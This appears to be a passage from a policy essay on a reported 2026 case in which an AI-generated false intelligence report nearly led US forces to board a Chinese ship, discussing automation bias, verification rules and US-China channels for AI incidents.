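One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since the tools spread. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI tools to the department's three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". More than 1.3 million of them had used one platform, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. At a hypothetical rate of one false report that got past its first readers per million prompts, 30 million prompts would produce 30 such reports.

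Most false reports would concern matters far less dangerous than a Chinese ship, and many would never become public. CNN learned of this one partly because so many people had prepared for the operation. If a false report led only to a wasted surveillance flight, the people who knew about it might have no reason to tell a journalist.

Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some officials also said that AI had put pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster. The claim about younger analysts is their older colleagues' impression, though it fits the experiments in which people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias. The pressure for speed is the greater worry, because it leaves even sceptical analysts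 too little time to check the tools' output.

### How close it came to war

A dispute over a similar accusation, made without AI, ended peacefully. In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. With China's agreement, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. China demanded an apology but did not get one.

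An armed boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous. It would have taken place during a war, without weeks of diplomacy, and China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993 and has kept ships in the region since 2008. Sailors could have died if the crew had resisted. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. War would have required several further decisions, but a professional military organisation had nearly acted on a chatbot's error.

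Biddle stresses that all of this happened under direct human supervision. People asked the question, released the report and planned the operation. A promise to keep humans in control, such as the one Presidents Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons, would have changed nothing.

### Remedies at home and between rivals

The simplest remedies are domestic. American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools and safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A common rule could require analysts to label AI-written text and attach the documents behind it. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, similarly recommended the old practice of checking information against several sources.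 A common rule would slow analysts down, which conflicts with the Pentagon's reason for adopting the tools.

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss military AI since 2019. In 2020 Fu Ying of Tsinghua and John Allen, then president of Brookings, described proposals from these talks, which included placing some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons. In 2024 the two institutions published a shared glossary, which is useful because negotiators cannot agree on "human control" if the English and Chinese terms mean different things. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese view of what the two governments could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

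The case of the ship suggests that rules on acceptable use should cover evidence as well as weapons. For example, each state could promise not to use force against the other's ships, aircraft or territory until a person had checked the original sources behind any AI assessment. Neither state could check whether the other was complying. But the promise would be a small burden, and it would give officers on both sides a reason to ask early the question that American officials asked late.

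Shen Yi of Fudan University argued in the same Global Times article that the two countries could cooperate without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data, and should concentrate on preventing technical failures from turning into security crises. Axios and Reuters reported that on 25 September, a week after CNN's story, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, following a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement built on the talks that the two leaders had called for in May and committed the two sides to keep talking, with the next exchange planned for November at the latest.

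Whether the channel would help in an emergency depends on who answers it, how quickly, and what each side has agreed to report. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a channel that both sides answered might not have prevented the boarding. Asking Beijing about the cargo would have revealed that the United States was watching the ship, and if the report had been true, the crew might have thrown the evidence overboard. The channel would have been more useful afterwards, to explain the mistake before China decided how to respond.

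### The five questions in intelligence, targeting and command

A long list of targets is most useful at the start of a war, before the enemy moves what it can. The first day of the war in Iran shows how much a state with such a list can hit when it chooses the moment. This gives its rivals a reason to disperse their forces or strike first. But Iran could not retaliate on the same scale, and a similar opening attack on a country that could would be much riskier.

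None of these operations targeted the weapons of a nuclear-armed state, so they do not show whether AI can find a second-strike force. Surface ships and aircraft are easier to track than submerged missile submarines, which do not appear in shipping data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jing'an, a Chinese company, claimed to have located more than 100 American warships in a few days in early 2026 by comparing large amounts of ship and flight data. American officials doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate the military's hidden communications.

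In this case the United States misjudged what a rival's ship was doing, whereas attribution is usually a problem for the victim of an attack. If the United States had boarded the ship, China would have had to decide whether Washington believed its own report. China might well have doubted it, since many people there never accepted that the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an accident.

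The officials who spoke to CNN said the time saved by AI went into producing more reports sooner. AI could instead give leaders more time, by doing in minutes what used to take analysts days. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers less than 700 kilometres in a day, so commanders probably had hours to ask for a second source.

A rival would have little warning that another state had gained a lead in this domain. It can read in the press that 1.3 million Americans have used a chatbot at work, but it cannot tell from that number whether the software makes their intelligence work better or worse. A new model inside a system like Maven would be as hard to detect from outside as a software update to sonar or drones.
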